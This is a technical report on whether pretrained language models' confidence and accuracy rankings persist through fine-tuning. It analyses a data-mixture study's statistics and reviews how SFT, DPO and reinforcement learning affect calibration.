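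The experiment gives better evidence that confidence rankings survived less well in the large models than that accuracy rankings survived better. The correlation for confidence was lower in the large models than in the small ones on 15 benchmarks, including all 11 in commonsense and science. PIQA and SIQA account for about 40% of the total drop, but without them the average would still fall from 0.63 to 0.46. The correlation for accuracy was higher in the large models on 11 benchmarks and lower on 8. Most of the net rise comes from MNLI and WinoGrande, where the correlation went from negative to positive. Without those two, the average for accuracy would be 0.58 in the small models and 0.60 in the large ones.

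### Differences between kinds of task

The average correlation within each category shows where the drop in confidence happened.

| Category | Accuracy, 240M | Confidence, 240M | Accuracy, 1B | Confidence, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (7 benchmarks) | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Science (4) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Inference (4) | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Semantic (5) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

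Even in the small models, where confidence looks most stable, its stability depends on the kind of task. The confidence rankings survived very well on commonsense and science but hardly at all on inference. The small size of some inference benchmarks, such as CB with 56 questions, doesn't fully explain this, because MNLI has 9,815 questions and its correlation for confidence was only 0.16.

Commonsense and science tasks account for nearly all of the drop at the larger size, and commonsense alone accounts for about two thirds. Inference tasks were already low, so they had little room to fall. Semantic tasks dropped only slightly and had the highest average for confidence in the large models, but the lowest for accuracy.

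Fan and colleagues recommend commonsense and science benchmarks to developers who want an early idea of how a model will do after fine-tuning. For accuracy, the averages support this. They list HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA (a test of cause and effect) and QQP (a test of whether two questions are duplicates) as the most reliable benchmarks, and require a correlation above 0.6 for both accuracy and confidence at both model sizes. But by their own figures, only HellaSwag and COPA meet this requirement. PIQA has a correlation of 0.18 for confidence in the large models, and QQP has 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for confidence.

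### Whether the same models are confident on different benchmarks

A cross-stage correlation compares models' confidence on the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show that a model has one level of confidence for all tasks. Suppose three models rank in opposite orders of confidence on trivia and law. If fine-tuning raises every model's confidence by 10 points on both benchmarks, the cross-stage correlation is still 1 on each.

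Fan and colleagues therefore also computed correlations between different benchmarks. For example, they checked whether the models that were more confident on PIQA, among the nine they tested, were also more confident on SIQA. They did this after pretraining, after fine-tuning, and across the two stages, pairing confidence on one benchmark before fine-tuning with confidence on another after it. They then averaged the correlations over all pairs within a category, such as the 21 pairs formed by the seven commonsense benchmarks, and called the result "coherence".

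In the small models, coherence for confidence was 0.73 within commonsense and 0.85 within science, so a small model that was confident on one benchmark in either category was usually confident on the others in that category. Across the full set of benchmarks, models that were more confident on one benchmark before fine-tuning also tended to be more confident on others after it. The tendency therefore extended beyond closely related tasks and at least partly survived fine-tuning.

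In the large models, coherence fell to 0.24 within commonsense and 0.58 within science, and correlations across all benchmarks were more mixed. Inference was again an exception, the only category where coherence for confidence was higher in the large models than in the small ones.

By contrast, coherence for accuracy within commonsense was negative at both sizes, so a mixture that helped on one benchmark tended to hurt on another. Code is one likely reason. Among the large models, those with more code in their mixture tended to have lower accuracy on PIQA (correlation −0.77) but higher accuracy on SIQA (0.51). The researchers suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning. In science, coherence for accuracy after pretraining rose from 0.24 in the small models to 0.50 in the large ones. Fine-tuning lowered it to −0.19 in the small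 models and 0.17 in the large ones.

On the commonsense tasks, the small models' mean confidences moved together while their accuracies tended to move in opposite directions. This helps to rule out a shared rise in knowledge as the explanation for the shared rise in confidence. Something other than accuracy must have made some of the models more confident across these tasks.

### A general profile in small models, task-specific ones in larger models

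Fan and colleagues conclude that a small model's level of confidence is a "global property" that carries over from one benchmark to another and from pretraining to fine-tuning. They think larger models reorganize their confidence during fine-tuning and develop a different profile for each task. They regard this as a refinement, because a model with separate profiles could in principle match its confidence to each task.

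In this report's terms, this claim is about a shared level and doesn't directly bear on a shared correction or a shared signal. Models could keep the same confidence ranking on every benchmark and still need a different temperature on each one, and their confidence might not separate right answers from wrong ones on any of them.

The claim about level covers only relative confidence. Some mixtures produced small models that were more confident than the others on many benchmarks, but this doesn't show that any of those models was overconfident on all of them. Showing that would require comparing each model's confidence with its accuracy. The researchers often call these patterns "calibration", which overstates the evidence, because neither kind of confidence correlation uses the correct answers. They examined the relation between confidence and accuracy separately and found that, for most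 categories, it changed little with fine-tuning.

For the larger models, the lower cross-stage correlations show that fine-tuning changed the order of the models on many benchmarks. Fine-tuning could do this even if confidence stayed general, for instance by making one model more confident on every task and another less confident on every task. The drop in coherence is the evidence that confidence became more task-specific. Coherence within commonsense and science was still positive at 1 billion parameters, so the larger models still seem to have a shared level of confidence, though it is weaker.

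The difference between the sizes could have other explanations, and nine models are few for a reliable correlation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is narrow. They tested two sizes and suggest repeating the comparison at 7 billion parameters or more, where the trend could continue, grow or reverse. They used one fine-tuning dataset and no preference training or reinforcement learning, so the results may not apply to models trained with those methods. The nine mixtures are a small sample of the possible ones, and the benchmarks don't cover writing code, long documents or safety.

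### Later tests of the same question

The paper appeared in February 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a version with larger models since. Several later studies examine parts of the question.

Two of the studies look only at performance. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters with their post-trained versions. The pretrained models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests was only weakly related to how well the post-trained models answered open medical questions. A much better predictor was how often the pretrained models preferred the better of two responses, one of which broke some of the requirements for a good answer. On a benchmark of complex instructions, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with performance after post-training. An accuracy ranking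 may therefore be a poor guide when the task changes between stages. In the experiment on data mixtures, the benchmarks and their format stayed the same, which probably made it easier for rankings to survive.

The other is a small programming test in *Before They Can Solve* (2026), which fine-tuned three pretrained models with the same recipe and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Two of the three, Nemotron-3-Nano and Nemotron-3-Super, solved 28.5% and 53.1% of the problems. Three measurements on the pretrained models had already ranked them in that order, although a multiple-choice test of code changes separated them by only one point. When the researchers built the measurements from other sets of solution attempts, the agreement was weaker for some of them. With three models, the result shows only that a ranking can survive fine-tuning when the models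 share a recipe.

The closest later study of confidence is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), which covers six models of up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model for translation, question answering or mathematics and computed 12 measures of confidence before and after, giving 216 combinations. The measures used token probabilities, agreement among samples, or both. The researchers then removed outputs from least to most confident and tracked the average quality of the rest. They call the result calibration, but it shows how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones, which this report calls discrimination.

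Fan and colleagues tested whether models keep their order on a benchmark, while this study tested whether a single model's confidence still ranks its outputs after fine-tuning. A model could remain the most confident of nine even if its confidence no longer identified its best answers. The training also differed, since the researchers in this study trained each model on the task they then tested, rather than on a broad set of instructions.

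After fine-tuning, the ranking of outputs was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the worse cases and 47 of the better ones. One further pass through the data could also lower the score by as much as 0.29, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. The confidence measure that ranked outputs best after a few passes was not always the best one later. The researchers conclude that nobody can predict from the pretrained model whether fine-tuning will improve or worsen the ranking.

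The nearly even split may come from how the measures were scored. Some of the 12 measures rise with a model's confidence, while others, such as the entropy of its token probabilities, fall. The scores for the two types often changed by almost the same amount in opposite directions. For one small model on translation, the score for average token probability rose by 0.209 and the score for average token entropy fell by 0.208. The scores would change this way if the researchers had not reversed the sign for entropy, and the split would then be roughly even whatever effect fine-tuning had. The size of the changes doesn't depend on the sign, and on mathematics it was about 0.47 for nearly every measure in the two smallest models.

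## Why confidence can look more stable than accuracy in small models

In Fan and colleagues' small models, fine-tuning changed the ranking by confidence less than the ranking by accuracy, with average correlations of 0.66 and 0.49. The researchers conclude that a small model acquires a general level of confidence in pretraining and keeps it. But similar numbers could arise if accuracy is noisier than confidence, or if some data mixtures make all of a model's probabilities more extreme. Nine models may also be too few to tell. These results are about a shared level of confidence and don't show whether a correction or a signal is also shared.

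### Accuracy is harder to measure

A model's accuracy on a benchmark depends partly on which questions are in it. If a model is right half the time, the standard error of its accuracy on n questions is √(0.25 / n). This is the typical distance between its measured accuracy and its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points on the 1,267 questions of WinoGrande and 6.7 points on the 56 questions of CB. If the mixtures change accuracy by only a point or two, the models' ranking can easily change by chance.

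Mean confidence has much less of this noise because each answer scores either 0 or 1 for accuracy, whereas confidences on two-option questions might mostly lie between 0.5 and 0.8. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the standard error of mean confidence on WinoGrande is only 0.3 points.

Noise lowers correlations. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the models. For example, if true accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across the mixtures and the noise has one of 1.2 points, reliability is 1 / (1 + 1.44), or about 0.4. The effect on a correlation, called attenuation, is

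r_observed = r_true × √(reliability before × reliability after)

Suppose fine-tuning preserves the accuracy and confidence rankings equally well, with a true correlation of 0.9 for each. If reliability at both stages is 0.4 for accuracy and 0.95 for confidence, the observed correlations are 0.36 for accuracy and 0.86 for confidence. Confidence would look far more stable only because it is measured more reliably. The correlations measured on SIQA, 0.30 for accuracy and 0.93 for confidence, are fairly close to these.

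*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why accuracy is erratic. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question gets it right if the other options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5. Accuracy therefore depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong answers, which changes irregularly as models grow. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers rescaled the options' probabilities to add up to 1, that share fell to about 40%, and it fell further for accuracy.

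Confidence in the selected answer has no such jumps. If a small change in training moves the top two options from 0.41 and 0.39 to 0.39 and 0.41, the answer can change from right to wrong, but confidence is 0.41 both times. Smooth measures aren't always predictable, though. The Brier score is also smooth, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that using it did not recover the predictability lost in the rescaling. They did not test confidence in the selected answer.

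### Noise from training

The choice of questions is probably not the main source of noise in this experiment. All nine models answered the same questions before and after fine-tuning, so much of the effect of that choice is common to them all. The results of Fan and colleagues fit this. In the small models, the correlation for accuracy averaged 0.49 on the ten benchmarks with the fewest questions and 0.48 on the ten with the most. CB, which has the fewest questions, had a correlation of 0.73.

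Training is also random. Developers set a seed, a number that determines a model's starting values and often the order of its training data, and a different seed produces a slightly different model. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values, and compared how much accuracy and mean confidence varied between them.

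| Benchmark | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of mean confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2.04 | 0.08 |
| SIQA | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| PIQA | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Accuracy varied at least five times as much as confidence on all four. This may understate the usual noise in accuracy, because all ten models read their training data in the same order. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) changed the order as well and found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most tasks for some 1-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning adds more noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the usual sampling error. Fan and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we can't tell which differences between their mixtures would disappear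 with a new seed.

A measure with low noise can still be unreliable if the real differences between mixtures are also small. In the models of Madaan and colleagues, mean confidence on PIQA was 51.7%, barely above the minimum of 50%, although accuracy was 77%. Confidence values in such a narrow range may hardly differ between mixtures.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) calculates a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark by dividing spread by noise. Spread is the difference in score between the best and worst models, and noise is the variation in score among the last saved versions of a model in training, both scaled by the average score. Researchers often train small models on different collections of text to predict which collection would be best for a large model. Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often these predictions were right.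 Neither spread nor noise alone was a good predictor of how often they were right.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with likelihood, a score based on the log-probability of the correct answer. The table below shows five benchmarks that also appear in the fine-tuning experiment, including ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge. The last column gives the correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning in Fan and colleagues' small models.

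| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, likelihood | Pairs ranked correctly, accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly, likelihood | Accuracy correlation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% | 0.76 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% | 0.99 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% | 0.50 |
| SIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% | 0.30 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% | 0.87 |

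The first four benchmarks fit the idea that noise hides a stable accuracy ranking, since the two with higher ratios for accuracy also have the higher correlations. PIQA doesn't fit, because it has the lowest ratio but its accuracy ranking changed little with fine-tuning.

The inference benchmarks are a bigger problem for this explanation. In the small models, accuracy rankings carried over better than confidence rankings on CB (0.73 against 0.01) and on RTE, a similar test with 277 questions (0.51 against 0.11). If noise in accuracy were the main cause, confidence rankings should have carried over better, especially on such short tests. Noise could explain some of confidence's advantage on benchmarks like SIQA, but not the overall pattern.

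### A stable score need not track right answers

Likelihood and confidence are both smooth measures, but only likelihood depends on which answer is correct. This difference matters when researchers use small models to predict the results of larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. They ranked the collections by average accuracy at 150 million parameters, and about 80% of pairwise comparisons matched the ranking at 1 billion.

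In most of the small models, the probability of the correct answer predicted the later accuracy ranking at least as well as accuracy did, and on five of the ten benchmarks it predicted the ranking better. In models closer to 1 billion parameters, accuracy tended to be the better predictor. We would expect this pattern if noise hides real differences in accuracy mainly in small models.

But the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the correct one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a high total may mean the model has read text from the same domain as the task. A score can therefore be stable, and even useful for choosing data, without measuring whether the model prefers the right answer.

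In a later study of the same models, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked at uncertainty more directly. They ran models over solutions written by experts or strong models and recorded statistics of the next-token predictions. One statistic was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The best measure ranked the 25 collections as well as ordinary testing did, with about 10,000 times less computation.

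In a separate test on 18 reasoning models, the best single measure had an average rank correlation of only 0.62 with accuracy, even though the researchers chose it after seeing the results. When they selected three measures on some tasks and tested the combination on others, the average correlation was 0.78. The selected measures often included entropy. A model's uncertainty gives some information about its ability, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy.

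### Sharper probabilities as a common cause

Some mixtures might produce models whose probabilities are sharper, meaning closer to 0 and 1, on all text. In the planet example, Jupiter's probability was 0.64. If training on another mixture multiplied all four scores by 1.5, that probability would rise to 0.78. The model would still choose Jupiter, so its accuracy would not change. The same would happen on every question, and mean confidence would rise on every benchmark:

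confidence of a model on a benchmark ≈ benchmark average + benchmark sensitivity × sharpness of the model

If sharpness also persisted through fine-tuning, models would rank in the same order of confidence on every benchmark. Their relative confidence would then be general, but their calibration would not, because greater sharpness improves calibration in an underconfident model and worsens it in an overconfident one. Setting a different temperature for each model could cancel the differences in sharpness.

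The way the researchers compute confidence may add to the effect. Fan and colleagues do not specify whether they rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.04 and 0.02 because it was trained on more text with similar wording. The second model's confidence is twice as high without rescaling, but both models have a confidence of 0.67 with it.

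Sharpness fits the results on commonsense and science, where the small models that were confident on one benchmark were usually confident on the others. It also explains how confidences could rise together while accuracies moved in opposite directions. But sharpness should affect inference benchmarks too, and the confidence rankings were hardly preserved there. The fine-tuning examples may be responsible, because they include FLAN v2, a collection of existing language tasks, including inference tasks, rewritten as instructions. Training on these tasks could change a model's preference for particular answer labels, whatever its sharpness was before, but nobody has tested this in these models.

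### Nine models that are not independent

A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r across n models is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert back. With nine models, the interval is −0.01 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.66 and −0.35 to 0.84 for a correlation of 0.41. On a single benchmark, the difference between the small and large models could therefore easily be due to chance.

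Averaging over 20 benchmarks helps less than it seems, because the same nine models took all of them. If one model happens to become unusually confident, it can shift many correlations together. When the errors in k correlations are themselves correlated at ρ, the error of their average, relative to that of a single one, is

√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

Averaging 20 benchmarks would reduce the error to 22% of a single benchmark's if their errors were independent, but only to 72% if the correlation between them (ρ) were 0.5. The general pattern of confidence that Fan and colleagues found in the small models further limits the benefit of averaging, because benchmarks on which the same models are confident provide little separate evidence. The models aren't fully independent either, since each shares its web collection with two others.

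### Other differences between the models

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) discusses experiments that use small models in place of ones too expensive to train repeatedly. Such experiments can establish cause and effect if researchers control everything else, but Fan and colleagues did not control several things, including the source of the code in their mixtures. The three RefinedWeb mixtures take their code from the StarCoder collection, while the other six use The Stack v2. Code makes up 25% to 45% of each mixture, so an apparent effect of the web collection on confidence could come from the code.

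The amount of pretraining is also unclear. The paper's main text gives 12 billion tokens for the small models and 52 billion for the large ones, or roughly 50 tokens per parameter for both. But the table of settings lists 200,000 steps for both sizes, each with 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which makes about 210 billion tokens. That is about 870 tokens per parameter for the small models and 210 for the large ones. If the table is correct, the small models had four times as much training for their size, which could affect how much fine-tuning changes them.

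In fine-tuning, the large models took twice as many steps as the small ones at half the learning rate, so the total size of the steps was about the same. But the extra passes through the examples could have changed the large models' confidence even if model size had no effect.

Learning rates can alter rankings in pretraining too. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared how data recipes rank in small and larger models. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at standard learning rates, and above 0.92 when they were trained at much lower ones. The study compares model sizes rather than training stages, but it shows that training settings can determine whether a ranking looks stable. Fan and colleagues used one pretraining learning rate for both of their model sizes.

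### What survives

Confidence rankings are preserved less well in the large models, and this result is harder to explain away. It appears on 15 of the 20 benchmarks, and noise in accuracy can't cause it because the calculation doesn't use accuracy.

Noise in confidence is also an unlikely cause. Noise alone could lower the commonsense average from 0.87 to 0.40 only if the reliability of confidence in the large models were about 0.46 or lower, which would mean that random variation was slightly larger than the real differences between mixtures. In Madaan and colleagues' runs, confidence varied randomly by less than 0.1 points on all four commonsense benchmarks listed above. Mixtures as different as these probably change confidence by more than that, although fine-tuning adds noise that those runs did not include.

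The 15 falls are still weaker evidence than they look. A split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the benchmarks were independent and a rise was as likely as a fall. But 11 of the 15 falls are in commonsense and science, where the small models' confidences moved together. The other nine benchmarks split evenly, with four falls, four rises and one tie. The drop is therefore reasonably well supported for commonsense and science, but not as a general effect. Its cause could be model size, the extra passes through the fine-tuning data or the amount of pretraining.

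### An experiment to separate the explanations

Magnusson and colleagues have already released many of the models needed for a better test, with three complete runs for each of the 25 collections at 1 billion parameters and partial repeats at smaller sizes. Researchers could complete the repeats at one small size, then fine-tune all the models on the same examples with several seeds. With 25 collections instead of nine mixtures, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.66 would narrow to between 0.36 and 0.84.

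Comparing the variation between seeds with the variation between collections would give the reliability of accuracy and of confidence. Dividing each observed correlation by √(reliability before × reliability after) would then estimate the correlation without noise.

To test for sharpness, the researchers could measure each model's entropy on ordinary web text, where there is no question to answer. They could then compute how strongly confidence before and after fine-tuning correlate once this sharpness, s, is held constant:

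r_partial = (r_ba − r_bs × r_as) / √[(1 − r_bs²)(1 − r_as²)]

Let r_ba be the correlation between confidence before and after fine-tuning, and let r_bs and r_as be the correlations of sharpness with confidence before and after fine-tuning, respectively. Suppose r_ba is 0.9. If r_bs and r_as are both 0.95, the partial correlation controlling for sharpness is about zero, so sharpness explains all of the stability. If both are 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.87, so sharpness doesn't explain most of the stability.

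| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| After the correction for reliability, accuracy rankings survive as well as confidence rankings | Accuracy was noisier |
| Confidence rankings no longer survive once sharpness is held constant | Some mixtures make all probabilities sharper |
| Confidence rankings still survive, and models keep their order by overconfidence gap across benchmarks and stages | A general tendency to overconfidence or underconfidence |
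| With equal tokens per parameter and equal passes, confidence rankings still survive less well in the large models | Model size |

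## What post-training does to the match between confidence and accuracy

Fine-tuning can preserve a confidence ranking even if it makes every model overconfident, so users of a post-trained model also need to know whether its confidence still matches its accuracy. In most studies, answer probabilities match accuracy less well after post-training. How much worse the match gets depends on the training method and data, and researchers can recover some of the information in the pretrained model's confidence.

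### Alignment before and after fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues measured how well confidence matches accuracy with r_align, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence across the benchmarks in a category. The values below are averages over the nine data mixtures.

| Category | 240M, before SFT | 240M, after SFT | 1B, before SFT | 1B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
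| Commonsense | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Inference | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.39 |
| Semantic | −0.18 | −0.37 | −0.06 | −0.16 |

Fine-tuning changed six of the eight alignment values by 0.10 or less. The largest change was in inference at 1 billion parameters, where alignment went from slightly negative to moderately positive.

Science has the highest alignment. The answer format probably doesn't explain this, because nearly all science questions have four options. The science benchmarks also range from easy to hard, so a model gets a high alignment score if it is more confident on the easy ones.

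The low values are harder to interpret. All five semantic benchmarks offer two answers, and the larger models averaged about 53% on them after fine-tuning, barely better than guessing. On inference they averaged about 44%, where guessing would give 42%. When models are this close to guessing, accuracy can be higher on one benchmark than another because a model tends to answer "yes" and "yes" is correct more often on that benchmark. Such differences are weak evidence of what the model knows, so we shouldn't expect confidence to vary with them.

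Fan and colleagues interpret negative alignment as a sign that models are more confident when they are wrong. But r_align uses only benchmark averages, so it can be negative even if models are more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones on every benchmark. Testing the claim would require confidence scores for each answer.

### Whether the same mixtures stay well aligned

The averages could hide changes in individual models, so Fan and colleagues also checked whether the mixtures with the highest r_align before fine-tuning still had the highest r_align afterward.

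| Category | Persistence of r_align, 240M | Persistence of r_align, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Semantic | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Inference | −0.41 | −0.40 |

They conclude that fine-tuning reverses the pattern for inference, so that mixtures with good alignment before fine-tuning tend to have poor alignment afterwards. Nine mixtures are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.41 runs from −0.84 to 0.35, and only the correlation of 0.73 for commonsense is significant at the 5% level. Both model sizes gave a similar negative value, which supports the conclusion a little, but each r_align used in these correlations comes from only four benchmarks.

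Persistence can be low even if the match between confidence and accuracy didn't get worse. In the larger models, persistence for science was only 0.31, but average alignment was between 0.80 and 0.85 for all three web collections, both before and after fine-tuning. The three differed so little in alignment that their order hardly matters.

### Educational web text

Data filtering had its largest effect on inference. Before fine-tuning, small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational pages, were 5.0 points more accurate on inference than those trained on the lightly filtered RefinedWeb, but their r_align was much lower (−0.12 against 0.68). At 1 billion parameters both effects reversed, with FineWeb-Edu lowering accuracy by 4.4 points and raising r_align slightly, from −0.26 to −0.10.

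Fan and colleagues take this as a warning against using small models to choose data. But the reversal in alignment disappeared after fine-tuning, when FineWeb-Edu had the lower r_align at both sizes (0.31 against 0.43 in the small models and 0.42 against 0.66 in the large ones).

An invented example shows how easily a correlation over four benchmarks can change.

| Benchmark | Confidence | Accuracy, first model | Accuracy, second model |
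|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 50% | 34% | 34% |
| QNLI | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| RTE | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| CB | 52% | 40% | 60% |

The models differ only on CB, where the second gets about 11 more of the 56 questions right. This difference raises average inference accuracy by 5 points and lowers r_align from 0.96 to 0.33. The measured drop was larger, but it could have a similarly narrow cause, or it could come from the different code in the RefinedWeb mixtures.

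The results for science were steadier. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 2.1 points in the small models and 2.5 in the large ones, and lowered r_align by 0.14 and 0.03 respectively. Educational filtering therefore has no single effect on how well confidence follows accuracy.

### Why pretraining tends to calibrate

Calibration measures more directly whether confidence equals accuracy, and there is a good reason to expect it from pretraining. For each token, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose it meets many similar questions with two possible answers, and the answer it favours is right 60% of the time. If it gives that answer a probability of q, its average penalty is

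L(q) = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The expected penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. An overconfident model does worse because the penalty for a wrong answer grows very quickly as q approaches 1.

The argument is simple when the answer is a single token, but people usually want to know how confident a model is in the meaning of a longer answer. "Jupiter" and "It's Jupiter" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled many answers to each question, used another model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

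Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this confidence should be calibrated because pretraining should already have made any easily learned adjustment that reduces the training penalty. For example, if a model's answers are right 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could reduce the penalty by lowering the probability of its favoured answer whenever it is 70% confident. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. They have only partial proofs for their assumption that pretraining finds all the easily learned ones.

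The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. This is plausible for a short reply but not for a long calculation whose result depends on intermediate steps. The theory therefore predicts good calibration in pretrained models that answer in a word or a sentence, but makes no such prediction for models that reason step by step or have gone through post-training.

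Nakkiran and colleagues tested how well confidence matched accuracy on four sets of questions, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, each answering in a word, in a sentence or after written reasoning. Of the six combinations, only the pretrained models with short answers were reliably well calibrated. In the first version of the paper, they attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning. In the later conference version, they extended this conclusion to instruction tuning in general.

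This is some of the best evidence for a shared level of confidence, since a model calibrated on every task has an overconfidence gap near zero everywhere. But the theory doesn't guarantee such calibration. Pretraining minimizes the penalty over all of its text combined, so overconfidence on one subject could offset underconfidence on another. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have to assume that no easy improvement remains on any individual benchmark.

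### Why later training rewards certainty

Reinforcement learning has a different goal. Suppose the model receives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the same example, it chooses the favoured answer with probability q, so its average reward is

R(q) = 0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

| Probability of the favoured answer | Average penalty in pretraining | Average reward in reinforcement learning |
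|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.540 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |

The reward keeps rising until q reaches 1, so a model earns the most by always picking the likelier answer, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument in *Know When You're Wrong* for the most common reinforcement learning methods, in which every update raises the probability of an answer with even a slight advantage.

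*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, solutions sampled from the models nearly always gave the final decision a high probability. Training could have improved calibration by reinforcing attempts that ended in a more cautious probability, but there were hardly any.

Preference training has a similar effect. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, let d be the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss for a pair is

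loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−βd))]

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. If raters favour one answer in 60% of similar pairs, the average loss is lowest at d = ln(1.5) / β. With the β of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used, d is 8.1. Two answers that started out equally likely would end at 99.97% and 0.03%, although the raters were split 60 to 40. Training may stop before it gets that far, but it pushes towards near-certainty.

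### Calibration stage by stage

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report gave an early and much-cited example of calibration getting worse after pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that post-training can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. They attribute part of the problem to the chat format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one supplied by the user.

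Researchers can now examine the training stages separately because some developers release a model after each one. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Olmo2-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. They calculated each answer's probability by averaging the probabilities of its tokens. Olmo2-7B's last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.

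| After which stage | ECE of answer probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.212 | 0.205 |

Answer probability became less well calibrated at each stage of post-training, and the pretrained model was better calibrated than all three post-trained versions. The calibration of stated confidence improved at each stage and ended up about as good as that of answer probability. Tan and colleagues suggest that stated confidence depends on how well a model follows instructions, which post-training improves. The common finding that post-training harms calibration therefore applies to answer probabilities and may not hold for the percentages a model writes.

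*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the same sequence of stages in Tülu 3, a family based on Llama 3.1-8B, and counts wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence. They made up 3.83% of cases after the final stage, 13.7 times the share in the pretrained model and 37% more than after DPO. These ratios imply shares of about 0.3% after pretraining and 2.8% after DPO, so most of the increase came before reinforcement learning. The model's first-token probabilities also became sharper at each stage. Longer answers therefore can't be the only explanation, since an answer's length doesn't affect its first token.

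### Three methods on the same data

Each stage in these families uses different data, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same questions with SFT, DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. Each run lasted 1,600 steps and used a dataset with 5,000 examples for each of seven tasks, which were also the tasks in the test.

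For the four tasks with fixed answers, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all labels add up to 1. For the other three, the researchers asked the model whether its written answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
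| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

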